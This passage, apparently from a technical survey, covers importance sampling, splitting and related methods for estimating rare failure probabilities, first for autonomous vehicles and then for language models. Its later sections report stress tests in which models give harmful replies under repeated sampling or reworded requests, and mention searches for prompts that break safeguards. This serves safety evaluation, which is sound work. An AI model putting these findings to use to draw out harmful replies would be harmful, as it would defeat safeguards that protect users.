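The cross-entropy method is named after its measure of the gap between a proposal q and the ideal proposal q*. It minimises the average of ln(q*(x)/q(x)) under q*. When the proposal is a bell curve, the best choice has the same mean and covariance as the failing inputs. For the car with one failure region, the method therefore centres the proposal on the mean failure, (1.52, 3.05), instead of the most likely one. It also shrinks the variance in the direction of failure from 1 to about 0.07. In theory the estimate then has infinite variance, because the weights of severe failures grow without limit. The estimate is still usually close to the true failure probability, because these severe failures hold so little of it.

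The method needs both a graded score to set its temporary limits and a type of proposal that can match the failures. A single bell curve cannot match two separate failure regions. For the car that also hits slow pedestrians, the mean of all failures is (−0.68, 1.70), where the car brakes in time. In practice, the curve often settles on one region and misses the other.

Having many inputs causes a different problem. A full covariance has so many entries that the method estimates many of them slightly wrong, and these small errors multiply in the weights. If the car has 100 further inputs that do not affect safety, and the shifted proposal is 10% too wide in each, the number of runs needed for a given error rises 5.6-fold. With 1,000 such inputs, it rises more than five million-fold.

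El Masri and colleagues measured the effect on a system that fails when the sum of n standard normal inputs is at least 3√n, so that the failure probability is 1.35 × 10⁻³ for every n. With about 8,000 runs, the standard method was noticeably wrong at 15 inputs. At 30 inputs its average estimate was 5.8 × 10⁻⁸, and at 100 it did not finish. They corrected this by estimating the variance only in the direction of the mean failure and leaving it at 1 in every other direction, which cuts the number of fitted values at 30 inputs from 495 to 31. The average estimate was then within one per cent of the true value even at 300 inputs, though individual estimates varied by about 13 per cent. The corrected method still assumes that the system has a single failure region.

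### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting*, which structural engineers call *subset simulation*, needs no proposal distribution. It replaces one rare event with a sequence of common ones. Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, write the failure probability as a product, where F₁, F₂ and so on are events that come closer and closer to failure:

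P(fail) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(fail | F_m).

The algorithm chooses the events as it goes:

1. Draw N test points from p, run them and keep the worst tenth. Their highest score becomes the first level.
2. Make new points from each survivor. Change every input by a small random amount, and keep or undo each change with a probability that favours likely values. Run the system on the result, and go back to the previous point if the score is above the level.
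3. Once there are N points below the level, keep the worst tenth of these and set the next level.
4. When at least a tenth of the points are real failures, stop and multiply the fractions.

For the car with one failure region and the score 7 − u₁ − 2u₂, the levels are about 4.13, 1.80 and 0.09. Of the points below the last level, 87 per cent are failures, so the failure probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.87 = 8.7 × 10⁻⁴. With 1,000 points per level, this takes 3,700 runs. The relative error is at least 16 per cent, and somewhat larger in practice because points that descend from the same survivor are similar. Plain sampling with the same number of runs has a relative error of 56 per cent.

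Splitting handles many inputs better than a fitted covariance does, but it also needs a graded score, and it can lose a failure region at the first level because every later point is derived from the points kept there. If the runs that look worst early on are heading towards an unlikely failure, splitting discards the points that would have led to likelier failures, and small random changes cannot move a point from one region to the other.

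This happens in the problem on which the Hasofer–Lind–Rackwitz–Fiessler iteration settled on the wrong point. The system fails when u₁ exceeds 4 or u₂ exceeds 5, and near the origin the score falls much faster as u₂ rises than as u₁ rises. Kinnear and DiazDelaO tested *sequential importance sampling* on this problem, a close relative of splitting that replaces the sharp levels with smooth curves. Over 100 runs, the average estimate was 4.2 × 10⁻⁵, not far from the true 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, but the standard deviation was 2.8 times the average. The estimates fell into two groups, depending on whether the run had found the likelier region, so a tester who can run the method only once may get a poor estimate even though the average over many runs is good.

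### Deep-PrAE: a bound instead of an estimate

Arief and colleagues designed *Deep-PrAE* (deep probabilistic accelerated evaluation) so that errors in locating the failure region can only raise the estimated failure probability. The method assumes that making an input more extreme never turns a failure into a pass, a property they call *orthogonal monotonicity*. If the car is safe with u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 2, it must also be safe whenever u₁ is between 0 and 1 and u₂ is between 0 and 2. Each passing run therefore shows that every input in a whole rectangle is safe.

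The method works in two stages. The steps for standard normal inputs are:

1. Run a first batch of tests, drawn by any method that produces enough failures.
2. Mark as safe every point in a rectangle between the origin and a passing test.
3. Train a neural network to separate passes from failures. Then move its cut-off until everything it counts as safe lies inside the marked area.
4. Find the dominating points of the region that the network counts as failing, using an exact optimiser.
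5. Sample from the mixture around those points to compute the probability of that region.

The region in step 5 contains every real failure, so its probability is an upper bound on the failure probability. The tester can get a lower bound in a similar way from the failing runs. The second stage uses the network instead of the simulator, so it needs no further simulator runs. The tester could also use the rectangles without the network, but sampling would be less efficient because the many corners of their staircase-shaped edge add dominating points.

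Arief and colleagues first tested Deep-PrAE on a problem with two inputs and two dominating points, with failure probabilities as low as 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴. The cross-entropy method with a single bell curve found only one of the two points and underestimated the probability by about half, although its reported error was mostly below 5 per cent. Splitting underestimated the probability by 30 to 40 per cent. Deep-PrAE started from the same poor cross-entropy samples, but its lower and upper bounds still contained the true probability. Using the rectangles alone produced 64 dominating points and an upper bound up to a hundred times looser than Deep-PrAE's.

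Their driving test has a car follow a human driver for 60 seconds. The human's acceleration changes every four seconds, which gives 15 inputs. At one setting of the car's controls, Deep-PrAE used 42 dominating points, while the rectangles alone produced 5,644. Checking whether the crash probability was below 10⁻⁸ took about 1,000 runs and 400 seconds, against an estimated 3.7 months for plain sampling. The quoted one per cent error measures how precisely the method computes its bound, not how close the bound is to the true crash probability. Nobody could measure that gap here because plain sampling found no crashes.

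The guarantee holds only if the monotonicity assumption does. Arief and colleagues describe the car-following problem as close to monotone, so even there the proof does not strictly apply. The car that hits both fast and slow pedestrians violates the assumption. When the pedestrian walks at average speed and the sensor delay is 3.5 standard deviations above average, at (0, 3.5), the car crashes. If the pedestrian walks one standard deviation slower, at (−1, 3.5), the input is more extreme but the car stops in time. If a tester can defend the assumption on physical grounds, a cautious bound is more useful than a precise estimate that may be half the true value.

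### Keeping several failure regions in view

Two recent methods try to find every important region without assuming monotonicity. *Subset adaptive importance sampling*, by Helal and Elvira, combines splitting levels with several bell-shaped proposals. At each level it picks the worst runs separately for each proposal, so runs from a proposal near one region cannot displace runs from the others. It assigns each surviving run to the proposal that fits it best, updates each proposal from the runs assigned to it, and computes every weight using the average density of all the proposals. The final estimate also reuses earlier rounds, but gives older rounds less influence.

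One of their test problems has four failure regions but only two most-likely failures, which are tied at a distance of 4 from the origin. The other two regions begin at 4.21, where the density is less than half as high, but they hold about 40 per cent of the failure probability of 6.4 × 10⁻⁵. With two proposals and 200 runs per proposal in each round, the method had a typical error of 34 per cent. With four proposals the error was 4.5 per cent. A tester who sampled only around the two most-likely failures could expect a shortfall similar to the 34 per cent error.

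The method also stayed stable on a problem with 80 inputs and a failure probability of 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, where its estimates varied by about 6 per cent. On the same problem, an older combination of splitting and importance sampling gave an average estimate of 5.6 × 10⁻¹². However, the method needed about 120,000 runs, with 3,000 for each of five proposals in each of about eight rounds. Plain sampling with that many runs would reach an error of 19 per cent.

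On another problem, the system fails 7.3 per cent of the time, and the failures are scattered across many regions. Helal and Elvira report an error of 3.5 per cent, using 30 proposals with 200 runs each over five rounds. Plain sampling with the same 30,000 runs has an error of about 2 per cent, so importance sampling is unnecessary when failures are this common.

*Niching importance sampling*, by Kinnear and DiazDelaO, looks for the regions one at a time. It borrows from evolutionary algorithms that keep separate populations around separate optima, or niches:

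1. Draw a starting point from p and move it towards failure with a single chain of small random changes.
2. When the chain reaches a failure or gets stuck, record where it ended.
3. Start a new chain, but reject any point that lies in the same niche as a recorded one. Add more and more random noise to the starting point until it lands outside the known niches.
4. Stop when no new niche turns up or the search has gathered a set number of failures, ten in the experiments.
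5. Explore around each recorded failure, fit a mixture proposal to the results and estimate the failure probability by importance sampling.

The method decides whether two points share a niche by running the system at their midpoint. If the midpoint is safer than both points, a ridge separates them and they count as different niches. For the car, the midpoint of (1.4, 2.8) and (−3.2, 0) is (−0.9, 1.4), which is safe, so the two regions count as different niches. Each comparison takes one run, and the test still works with hundreds of inputs.

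The table gives average estimates over 100 repetitions, with the standard deviation in brackets as a percentage of the average. Improved cross-entropy uses smooth limits and a mixture proposal.

| Problem | True value | Sequential importance sampling | Improved cross-entropy | Niching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ > 4 or u₂ > 5, 2 inputs | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ (280%) | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ (35%) | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ (7%) |
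| The same, spread over 100 inputs | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ (231%) | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ (24%) | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ (10%) |
| Four niches, 100 inputs | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ (406%) | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ (995%) | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ (11%) |
| Car suspension, 3 inputs | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ (25%) | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ (4%) |
| The same, spread over 300 inputs | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ (652%) | 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ (991%) | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ (12%) |

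Improved cross-entropy on the second problem is the most worrying entry because its repetitions agree fairly well, yet their average is more than 100 times too low. That average is almost exactly the probability of u₂ > 5 alone, so the method found only the unlikely region and missed the likely one. Agreement between repetitions is therefore poor evidence that the answer is right.

Niching used between 1,400 and 28,400 runs on these problems. Some of those runs are wasted when the system has only one region, and an irregular region can look like several. More seriously, the method will almost certainly underestimate the failure probability if the number of important regions exceeds its limit. Kinnear and DiazDelaO suggest watching the estimated number of niches and starting again with a higher limit if it comes close to ten.

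### Proposals for sequences of disturbances

When the input is a long sequence of disturbances, a single bell curve over the whole sequence has too many values to fit. It also ignores that the most dangerous disturbance depends on what has happened so far. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, train a neural network that reads the state s of the scene at each step and returns a bell curve for the next disturbance x. The weight of a whole run is then

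w = ∏ p(x_t | s_t)/q(x_t | s_t),

because the rest of the simulation behaves the same way under p and q and cancels out.

To train the network, the method keeps a set of runs and proposes a replacement for each. It accepts a replacement with probability min(1, w′/w), where w′ is the weight of the new run and w is the weight of the old one. These weights also include a smooth score for closeness to failure. The network then learns to reproduce the accepted runs. Delecki and colleagues tested the method on four simulations, with ten trials of 50,000 runs each. The last three columns give the average size of the relative error.

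| System | Disturbances per run | Failure probability | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy | State-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum balanced upright | 20 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 500 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 1,200 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 74% | 113% | 9% |

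The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right. The cross-entropy method, which here used the same proposal in every state, pushed it in only one direction. Its estimate was about half the true failure probability, and its ten trials differed by only a few per cent. The state-dependent network learned to push the pendulum in whichever direction it was already leaning, so it found failures on both sides.

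Each reference value comes from ten million plain runs and is uncertain by 4 to 7 per cent, so the smallest errors in the table may be partly due to errors in the reference values. The method must also read the state at every step.

Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, replaced the bell curves with a *diffusion model*, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, which turns random noise into a realistic sample through many small corrections. Their model generates sensor errors that make a car collide with another vehicle at a crossroads. Each sample contains four errors for each of 23 observations. In every round of training, the model generates a batch of samples, the simulator runs them, and the model learns from the 10% that came closest to a collision.

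For comparison, Wang and colleagues used plain sampling to find about a thousand or more real failures in each of four situations, always with the tested car coming from the south. The sampling took three weeks on a computer cluster. *Coverage* measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the variety among those real failures the generated failures reproduce.

| Other vehicle comes from | Collisions per million plain runs | Runs that collide: diffusion | Runs that collide: cross-entropy | Coverage: diffusion | Coverage: cross-entropy |
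|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.5 | 21% | 0% | 0.80 | none |
| North | 757 | 0.5% | 1.3% | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| West | 22 | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| East | 92 | 1.6% | 1.4% | 0.78 | 0.38 |

When both vehicles came from the south, the diffusion model produced collisions about 147,000 times as often as plain sampling. From the north, the increase was only sixfold, and the cross-entropy method produced collisions more often but with half the variety. From the west, the diffusion model's coverage was 0.43, so it missed much of the range of possible failures. A tester would not know this without running the many plain simulations that the model is meant to replace.

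These samples do not give a failure probability, because the 21 per cent is a property of the generator. Converting it to a failure probability would require the density q(x) of each sample, which depends on every path of small corrections that could have led to it. The training also does not weight samples by p(x), so the tester has to check whether they resemble real failures.

Common failures can easily crowd out rare ones. In a later paper, *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) first trained one model for all four directions. Collisions with vehicles from the north soon filled the training data, and the model ignored the other directions, so they trained four separate models. They then used the generated failures in a planner. As the car drives, the planner samples possible collisions from the current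 traffic and chooses accelerations that stay as far as possible from all of them. In simulation, it had fewer collisions and fewer delays than the original controller.

### One failure or many

A planner of that kind needs a set of failures, because avoiding only the most likely collision could steer the car into the next most likely one. A tester who wants to estimate the failure probability also needs a set, with failures from every region that contributes significantly to it. The most likely failure is enough to estimate this probability only when there is a single failure region with a nearly flat boundary. When there are hundreds of inputs, sampled failures also show what a typical failing run looks like.

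A sample of failures can leave out the most likely one. If an engineer draws ten failures at the crossing from the ideal proposal, there is a 29 per cent chance that none involves the parked van, even though the van causes more collisions than any other condition. A search for the most likely failure returns a collision involving the van, which the engineer can replay after every software change.

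Finding both the most likely failure and the failure probability takes little more work than finding one of them, because the most likely failure in each known region can serve as a centre of the mixture proposal. If the sampling then finds a failure with a higher p(x) than the supposed most likely one, the search stopped too early.

Before trusting the error bar, the tester can use failures from any other source to check whether the proposal misses a region of failures. For each known failure, the tester computes the weight p(x)/q(x), which needs no new run. In the car example with the single shifted bell curve, the weight is at most 0.0074 for the failures with fast pedestrians or long delays, but about 11,800 for the slow-pedestrian failure at (−3.2, 0). One failure like this from falsification, even if unlikely or badly ranked, would be enough to show that the proposal had left out a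 whole region.

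## Applying the search to language models

A language model receives a text, called the *prompt*, and writes a reply one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and picks the next one at random according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can produce either a safe reply or a harmful one. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in a million replies would occur about 2,500 times a day.

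The system under test is the model with its settings and any standing instructions from the developer. A test point is a prompt and the random draws that lead to a particular reply, so the disturbances are what users write and which tokens the model samples. A program called the *judge* classifies the reply as a failure or not. It may be a keyword search, a classifier trained to score toxicity, or a second language model with written instructions. Many judges return a score, which can guide a search in the same way as robustness.

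### Two sources of chance

Let p(c) be the share of users' prompts that are the prompt c, and let r(c) be the probability that a reply to c fails. The failure probability combines them:

P(fail) = Σ p(c) r(c), summed over all prompts.

Researchers use terms such as "rare-event probability" for different parts of this formula. Some fix one prompt and estimate r(c). Others draw prompts at random but make the model choose its most likely token at every step, so each prompt either always fails or never fails.

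Suppose model A always gives a harmful reply to one prompt in 10,000. Model B can fail on any prompt, but only in one reply out of 10,000. Users of the two models see failures equally often. A tester who repeats one ordinary prompt 50,000 times will almost certainly find B's fault and miss A's. A tester who tries 50,000 different prompts and always takes the most likely token will find A's fault and conclude that B never fails.

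In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much testers miss when they collect one reply per prompt. They sent 313 harmful requests to five small, openly available models trained to refuse them. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply.

| Model | One reply, most likely token at each step | 10,000 random replies |
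|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of replies per request can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when there were few replies per request, but to more requests when there were over 1,000.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compared shallow and repeated testing on the same set of about 90 safety prompts. The shallow test collected three replies per prompt at *temperature* 0, where the model always picks its most likely token, so the three replies should be nearly identical. The repeated test collected many more replies per prompt and also used temperatures of 0.5 and 0.8, which allow less likely tokens. Models with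 similar scores on the shallow test had substantially different failure rates on the repeated one. If a model fails on a prompt two per cent of the time, even three independent random replies would show no failure in 94 per cent of tests.

### Modelling what users write

A language model calculates the probability of each of its replies, which provides one part of the operational model. The other part, the probability p(c) of each prompt, has to be estimated separately. Nobody can list all possible prompts, and almost every long prompt is new, so counting past prompts gives most future ones a probability of zero.

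Testers often have another language model write the prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances this way. The generator defines a precise distribution of prompts, but real users may word their requests differently.

Small differences in wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the tested model. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability of a harmful reply from Phi-4 was about one in a million. For the rewording most likely to produce a harmful reply, it was 19 per cent, about 200,000 times higher. An operational model with the right topics but slightly wrong wording can therefore give a failure probability that is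 wrong by orders of magnitude.

Records of past use and a trial with a limited number of users would help. But Jones and colleagues point out that attackers adapt their prompts to the model, and that users find new uses for a model as its abilities grow. In a longer conversation, the user's next message also depends on the model's last reply, so the tester needs a simulated user, just as a driving test needs pedestrians who react to the car.

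### The most likely failing text

The probability of a reply y₁, y₂, …, y_T to the prompt c is a product with one factor per token:

p(y | c) = p(y₁ | c) × p(y₂ | c, y₁) × … × p(y_T | c, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

Text is discrete, so the product of a reply's token probabilities is a true probability, and a change of units cannot alter which failing reply is the most likely. But every extra token lowers the product, which favours short replies. As an invented example, suppose a model can fail with a blunt ten-token answer in which each token has a probability of 0.3, or with a detailed 200-token answer in which each has a probability of 0.8. The short answer has a probability of 6 × 10⁻⁶ and the long one 4 × 10⁻²⁰. But if the model can word the long answer in 10¹⁷ equally likely ways, long failures are together about 700 times as common as the short one.

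Dividing the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens removes the advantage of short replies, but the result no longer measures how often a reply occurs. Correcting for length also doesn't make the most likely text typical, for the same reason that the most likely combination of the car's 100 sensor errors isn't typical.

Repetition can also raise a text's probability. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) studied a very small model trained on simple children's stories and looked for stories that were hard to read. Some of the most extreme ones repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times. The model gave this text a high probability, although no person would write it, because another repetition becomes nearly certain once a text has repeated itself often enough. Fifty tokens with a probability of 0.98 each have a joint probability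 of 0.36, compared with 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ for fifty tokens of ordinary prose at 0.5 each. A search for the most likely hard-to-read story could easily return a text like this, whatever the other failures look like.

The same content can also appear in many wordings. Jones and colleagues give an example of two sentences that contain the same dangerous instructions in a different order. Each sentence has its own probability, but an engineer would call them one failure. Grouping replies by meaning and adding up the probabilities in each group is more useful, as is looking for the prompt with the highest p(c) r(c), which causes more failures than any other prompt. A prompt that makes up a thousandth of traffic and fails once in 100,000 replies causes twice as many failures as one that makes up a ten-millionth of traffic and fails five per cent of the time.

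### Drawing replies from an altered model

Angell and colleagues estimate small values of r(c) by importance sampling, with an altered copy of the model as the proposal distribution. The copy gives harmful replies more often, and the usual weights correct for the difference. Their estimates mostly agreed with those from plain sampling and needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

This agreement is only weakly tested for the rarest failures. If r(c) is 10⁻⁴, the 10,000 replies that Angell and colleagues drew for comparison contain one harmful reply on average, so the comparison value is uncertain by about 100 per cent. They also left out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful reply, including those where failures are rarest.

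Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, avoided this problem by choosing events whose probability they could measure precisely. Most of their 319 events were of the form "the token v appears somewhere in the reply". The probability of such an event is the average, over ordinary replies, of

Σ p(v | prompt and the tokens so far), summed over the steps before v first appears.

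A reply contributes to this average even if v never appears in it. If v has a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ at each of 50 steps, a single reply gives an estimate of 10⁻⁸.

For each event, Yang and colleagues trained an altered copy of the model and used it for importance sampling. They tested the method on GPT-2 Small, an early model with about 120 million parameters, using 50-token replies and events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. The method needed about 1,100 replies to estimate the probability to within a factor of ten in 95 per cent of attempts, while plain sampling needed 92 million. Including the training of the copy, the method used about 950 times less computation.

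For more common events, training takes more computation than it saves. One event, in which three words appear in a fixed order within ten tokens, had a probability of 10⁻⁴. The method needed 256 replies instead of 29,000, but more than twice as much computation in total. Training also needed a smooth signal that rises as the event gets closer. For a token, this signal is the token's probability, but no such exact signal exists for bad medical advice.

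Long replies make a good proposal harder to find, because the weight is a product of one probability ratio per token. If the altered copy makes each of the 50 tokens in one kind of failure ten per cent less likely than the original model does, each such failure gets a weight of about 190. These failures turn up rarely but dominate the estimate when they do, as the slow pedestrians did in the braking example.

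### Spending more effort on promising replies

Other methods keep the original model and change how they use it. Dorman and colleagues started from a complete reply, cut it at a random point and had the model write a new ending. They accepted or rejected the new version by a rule that favours high scores, and repeated this hundreds of thousands of times. They ran the process with several strengths of preference for high scores, then reweighted the results to estimate how often their story model produces texts of each reading difficulty. Using the same number of generated tokens as 4.2 million plain samples, they obtained estimates for texts far rarer than any in those samples.

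Nobody has checked those extreme values independently. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of the runs, some estimates for the rarest events changed by nearly 100%, so they consider only the order of magnitude reliable. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on their token events, it was accurate for moderately rare events but recorded no occurrence of any event with a probability below about 10⁻⁵.

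Liu and colleagues developed *weighted ensemble sampling*, a relative of multilevel splitting that carries weights instead of discarding everything below a level. It writes many replies in parallel and pauses at set points to decide which ones to continue:

1. Start N replies, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. Write the next stretch of every reply with the original model.
3. Sort the unfinished replies into groups that seem about equally likely to end in failure.
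4. Give every group the same number of replies by copying some and dropping others. Share the group's total weight equally among them.
5. Repeat until the replies are complete, then add up the weights of the failures.

For example, if 98 of 100 unfinished replies look harmless and two look suspicious, each group has 50 replies after step 4. Each harmless reply then has a weight of 0.0196, and each suspicious one has a weight of 0.0004. If five of the suspicious replies end in failure and none of the others do, the estimated probability of failure is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002. The estimate is right on average however the replies are grouped, but poor grouping makes it noisier.

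Besides grouping replies by the judge's score so far, Liu and colleagues tried a hybrid version that first groups them by the model's *activations*, the numbers the network computes internally as it writes, and switches to the score later. They did this because the score is not very informative when a reply is only a few words long.

One test of the method estimated the probability that a language model with 33 million parameters would write a toxic story, using 14,336 replies per estimate. For one prompt, sampling more than a million replies directly from the model gave a probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. The best hybrid version came within one per cent of this value on average, and the method of Angell and colleagues within 35 per cent. These percentages mean little, because the direct-sampling value is based on about 13 toxic stories and is itself uncertain by 28 per cent.

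The spread between repetitions is more informative. Plain sampling with 14,336 replies would have a standard deviation of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵. The two best hybrid versions had about 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, so they needed about half as many replies as plain sampling for the same precision. The method of Angell and colleagues had 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, worse than plain sampling. The one clear advantage of the hybrid versions was that they rarely returned an estimate of zero, whereas plain sampling would do so about 84 per cent of the time.

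On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the hybrid version came closer to the reference value than the other methods did in all three categories in the main comparison. In two of those categories, however, the model failed in two to four per cent of replies, and plain sampling with the same 1,024 replies would have been about as precise or slightly better.

### Rare prompts

Wu and Hilton studied the other source of chance, the prompt, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025). They drew prompts from a known distribution and asked how often a given token would be the model's top choice for the next token. The top choice is fixed for a given prompt, so every failure comes from an unusual prompt.

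Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the tests on the same three small models, with one, two and four layers, using tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The reference values came from 4.3 billion prompts per distribution, enough for only about four occurrences of each of the rarest tokens.

Wu and Hilton tried importance sampling over prompts, which often found no prompt that produced the rarest tokens and so gave an estimate of zero. Another of their methods splits the activations for each prompt into two parts and combines parts from different prompts. This produces n² artificial cases from n prompts, but it treats the two parts as independent and overestimates the probability of the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu instead applied multilevel splitting to the activations, using the target token's lead over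 the strongest competing token as the score. Activations are continuous, so the method can change them slightly, which is hard to do with words. The method's estimates were centred closer to the true values but scattered more widely from token to token.

Which method wins depends on how one scores the errors. The loss that Wu and Hilton used, for a true probability q and an estimate p, is

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1.

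Under the loss Wu and Hilton used, an estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. The method that overestimates scored better under this loss. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method was better on the models with one and four layers and roughly tied on the other. The original loss is also infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which a tester would not have. Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite and lets the user set how much more to penalise underestimates.

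### Forecasting from a small test set

Jones and colleagues combine both sources of chance. They estimate r(c) for a few hundred prompts and use the highest values to predict how high r(c) will go among many thousands. If Q(n) is the value that one prompt in n exceeds, they assume that for large n

−ln Q(n) = C n^(−k),

and they fit the constants C and k to the ten prompts with the highest r(c). Suppose that −ln Q is 20 for one prompt in 100 and 10 for one in 1,000, so it halves each time n grows tenfold. The forecast is 5 for one prompt in 10,000 and 2.5 for one in 100,000. In terms of Q itself, the values rise from 2 × 10⁻⁹ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, 0.7 per cent and 8 per cent. A test of 1,000 prompts would probably produce no failures, but a deployment of 100,000 could include a prompt that fails once in every twelve replies.

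In tests on Anthropic's 2024 Claude models, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest r(c) among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so the other forecasts must have been very far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low.

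For most of these tests, r(c) was the probability of one fixed sentence containing harmful instructions. Calculating this takes little compute but leaves out every other wording. A smaller experiment used actual replies and counted a reply as harmful if it contained a certain keyword. In that experiment, the method correctly predicted three times out of four whether the worst prompt would produce a harmful reply more than half the time.

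The highest r(c) does not determine the total risk. If 100,000 prompts each have an r(c) of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk separately.

Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast using their estimates of r(c) for whole replies. They randomly split 7,725 reworded requests into a test set and a larger "deployment" set, and predicted the worst cases in the deployment set well. Because the split was random, most requests had rewordings in both sets, which made the prediction easier than it would be for new topics.

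All these forecasts assume that test prompts and real-use prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ.

### Finding a failure and measuring its frequency

A tester who wants to improve a model may not need p(c). *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searches for groups of related mistakes, using only questions whose answers a program can check. A language model with web search and a programming tool writes the questions. The search is a Monte Carlo tree search like the one in adaptive stress testing, except that each node is a question and its value is the share of follow-up questions that the tested model got wrong. One branch of the search moves to new topics, and the other makes small changes to earlier questions to see whether a mistake recurs.

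Huang and colleagues then group the mistakes by both the question and how the answer was wrong. A language model describes each group by comparing typical mistakes with similar questions that the tested model answered correctly. They aim to find many kinds of mistake, with enough examples of each. If only the first five examples of each kind count, 100 examples of one kind score 5, while five examples of each of 20 kinds score 100.

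Llama-3.1-8B got 86 per cent of the questions wrong in a search that started from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. As with the near-collisions in adaptive stress testing, this share is not a failure probability. Yang and colleagues make the same point about searches for prompts that break a model's safeguards. Jones and colleagues add that an optimiser can miss failures if it searches over the wrong kind of prompt.

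Even a method designed to estimate how often failures occur can find many failures and still estimate their rate poorly. When Liu and colleagues grouped the unfinished stories by the judge's score alone, 97 per cent of the finished ones were toxic. The estimate was still noisier than one from plain sampling with the same number of replies, probably because most of the toxic stories continued from a few early openings.

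### The access each method needs

Developers can inspect their own models, but outside testers often can't.

| Method | What varies | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling (Broadwater) | Replies | Replies only |
| Search for groups of mistakes (Huang and colleagues) | Prompts | Replies only |
| Rewritten endings (Dorman and colleagues) | Replies | Continuations of a given text |
| Weighted ensemble, score only (Liu and colleagues) | Replies | Continuations of a given text |
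| Weighted ensemble, hybrid (Liu and colleagues) | Replies | Internal activations |
| Altered model (Angell and colleagues; Yang and colleagues) | Replies | The model's weights |
| Splitting on activations (Parulekar and Liu) | Prompts | Internal activations |
| Forecasting (Jones and colleagues) | Both | Token probabilities, or many replies |

The methods in the third and fourth rows are black-box, but they don't work if the provider stops users from writing the start of the model's reply. The largest savings over plain sampling came from Yang and colleagues' method, which needs the model's weights. The evidence for it comes from models with at most 2.6 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

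### When the judge is wrong

The judge's mistakes matter more as failures become rarer. If the judge recognises a share s of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of safe replies, the share of replies that it flags is

r s + (1 − r) f.

Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 replies, and the judge catches 90 per cent of failures but also flags one safe reply in 1,000. The judge then flags about one reply in 1,000 overall, so the estimated failure rate is about 100 times too high, and fewer than one in a hundred flagged replies is a real failure. Missed failures lower the estimate by only ten per cent of the true rate. They are more serious if they are all of one kind, such as harmful advice in a language the judge handles badly, because the tester then never learns that this kind of failure exists.

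With 10,000 replies per request, a judge that wrongly flags one safe reply in 10,000 would report at least one harmful reply for 63 per cent of requests, even if the model never failed. The results for Olmo-3-7B suggest that the judge did better than this, since only 17.9 per cent of requests drew a flagged reply. If the judge wrongly flagged safe replies at the same rate for every model and request, that rate could be at most about two in 100,000. But it may wrongly flag some models' safe replies more often than others'. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes but did not measure how many.

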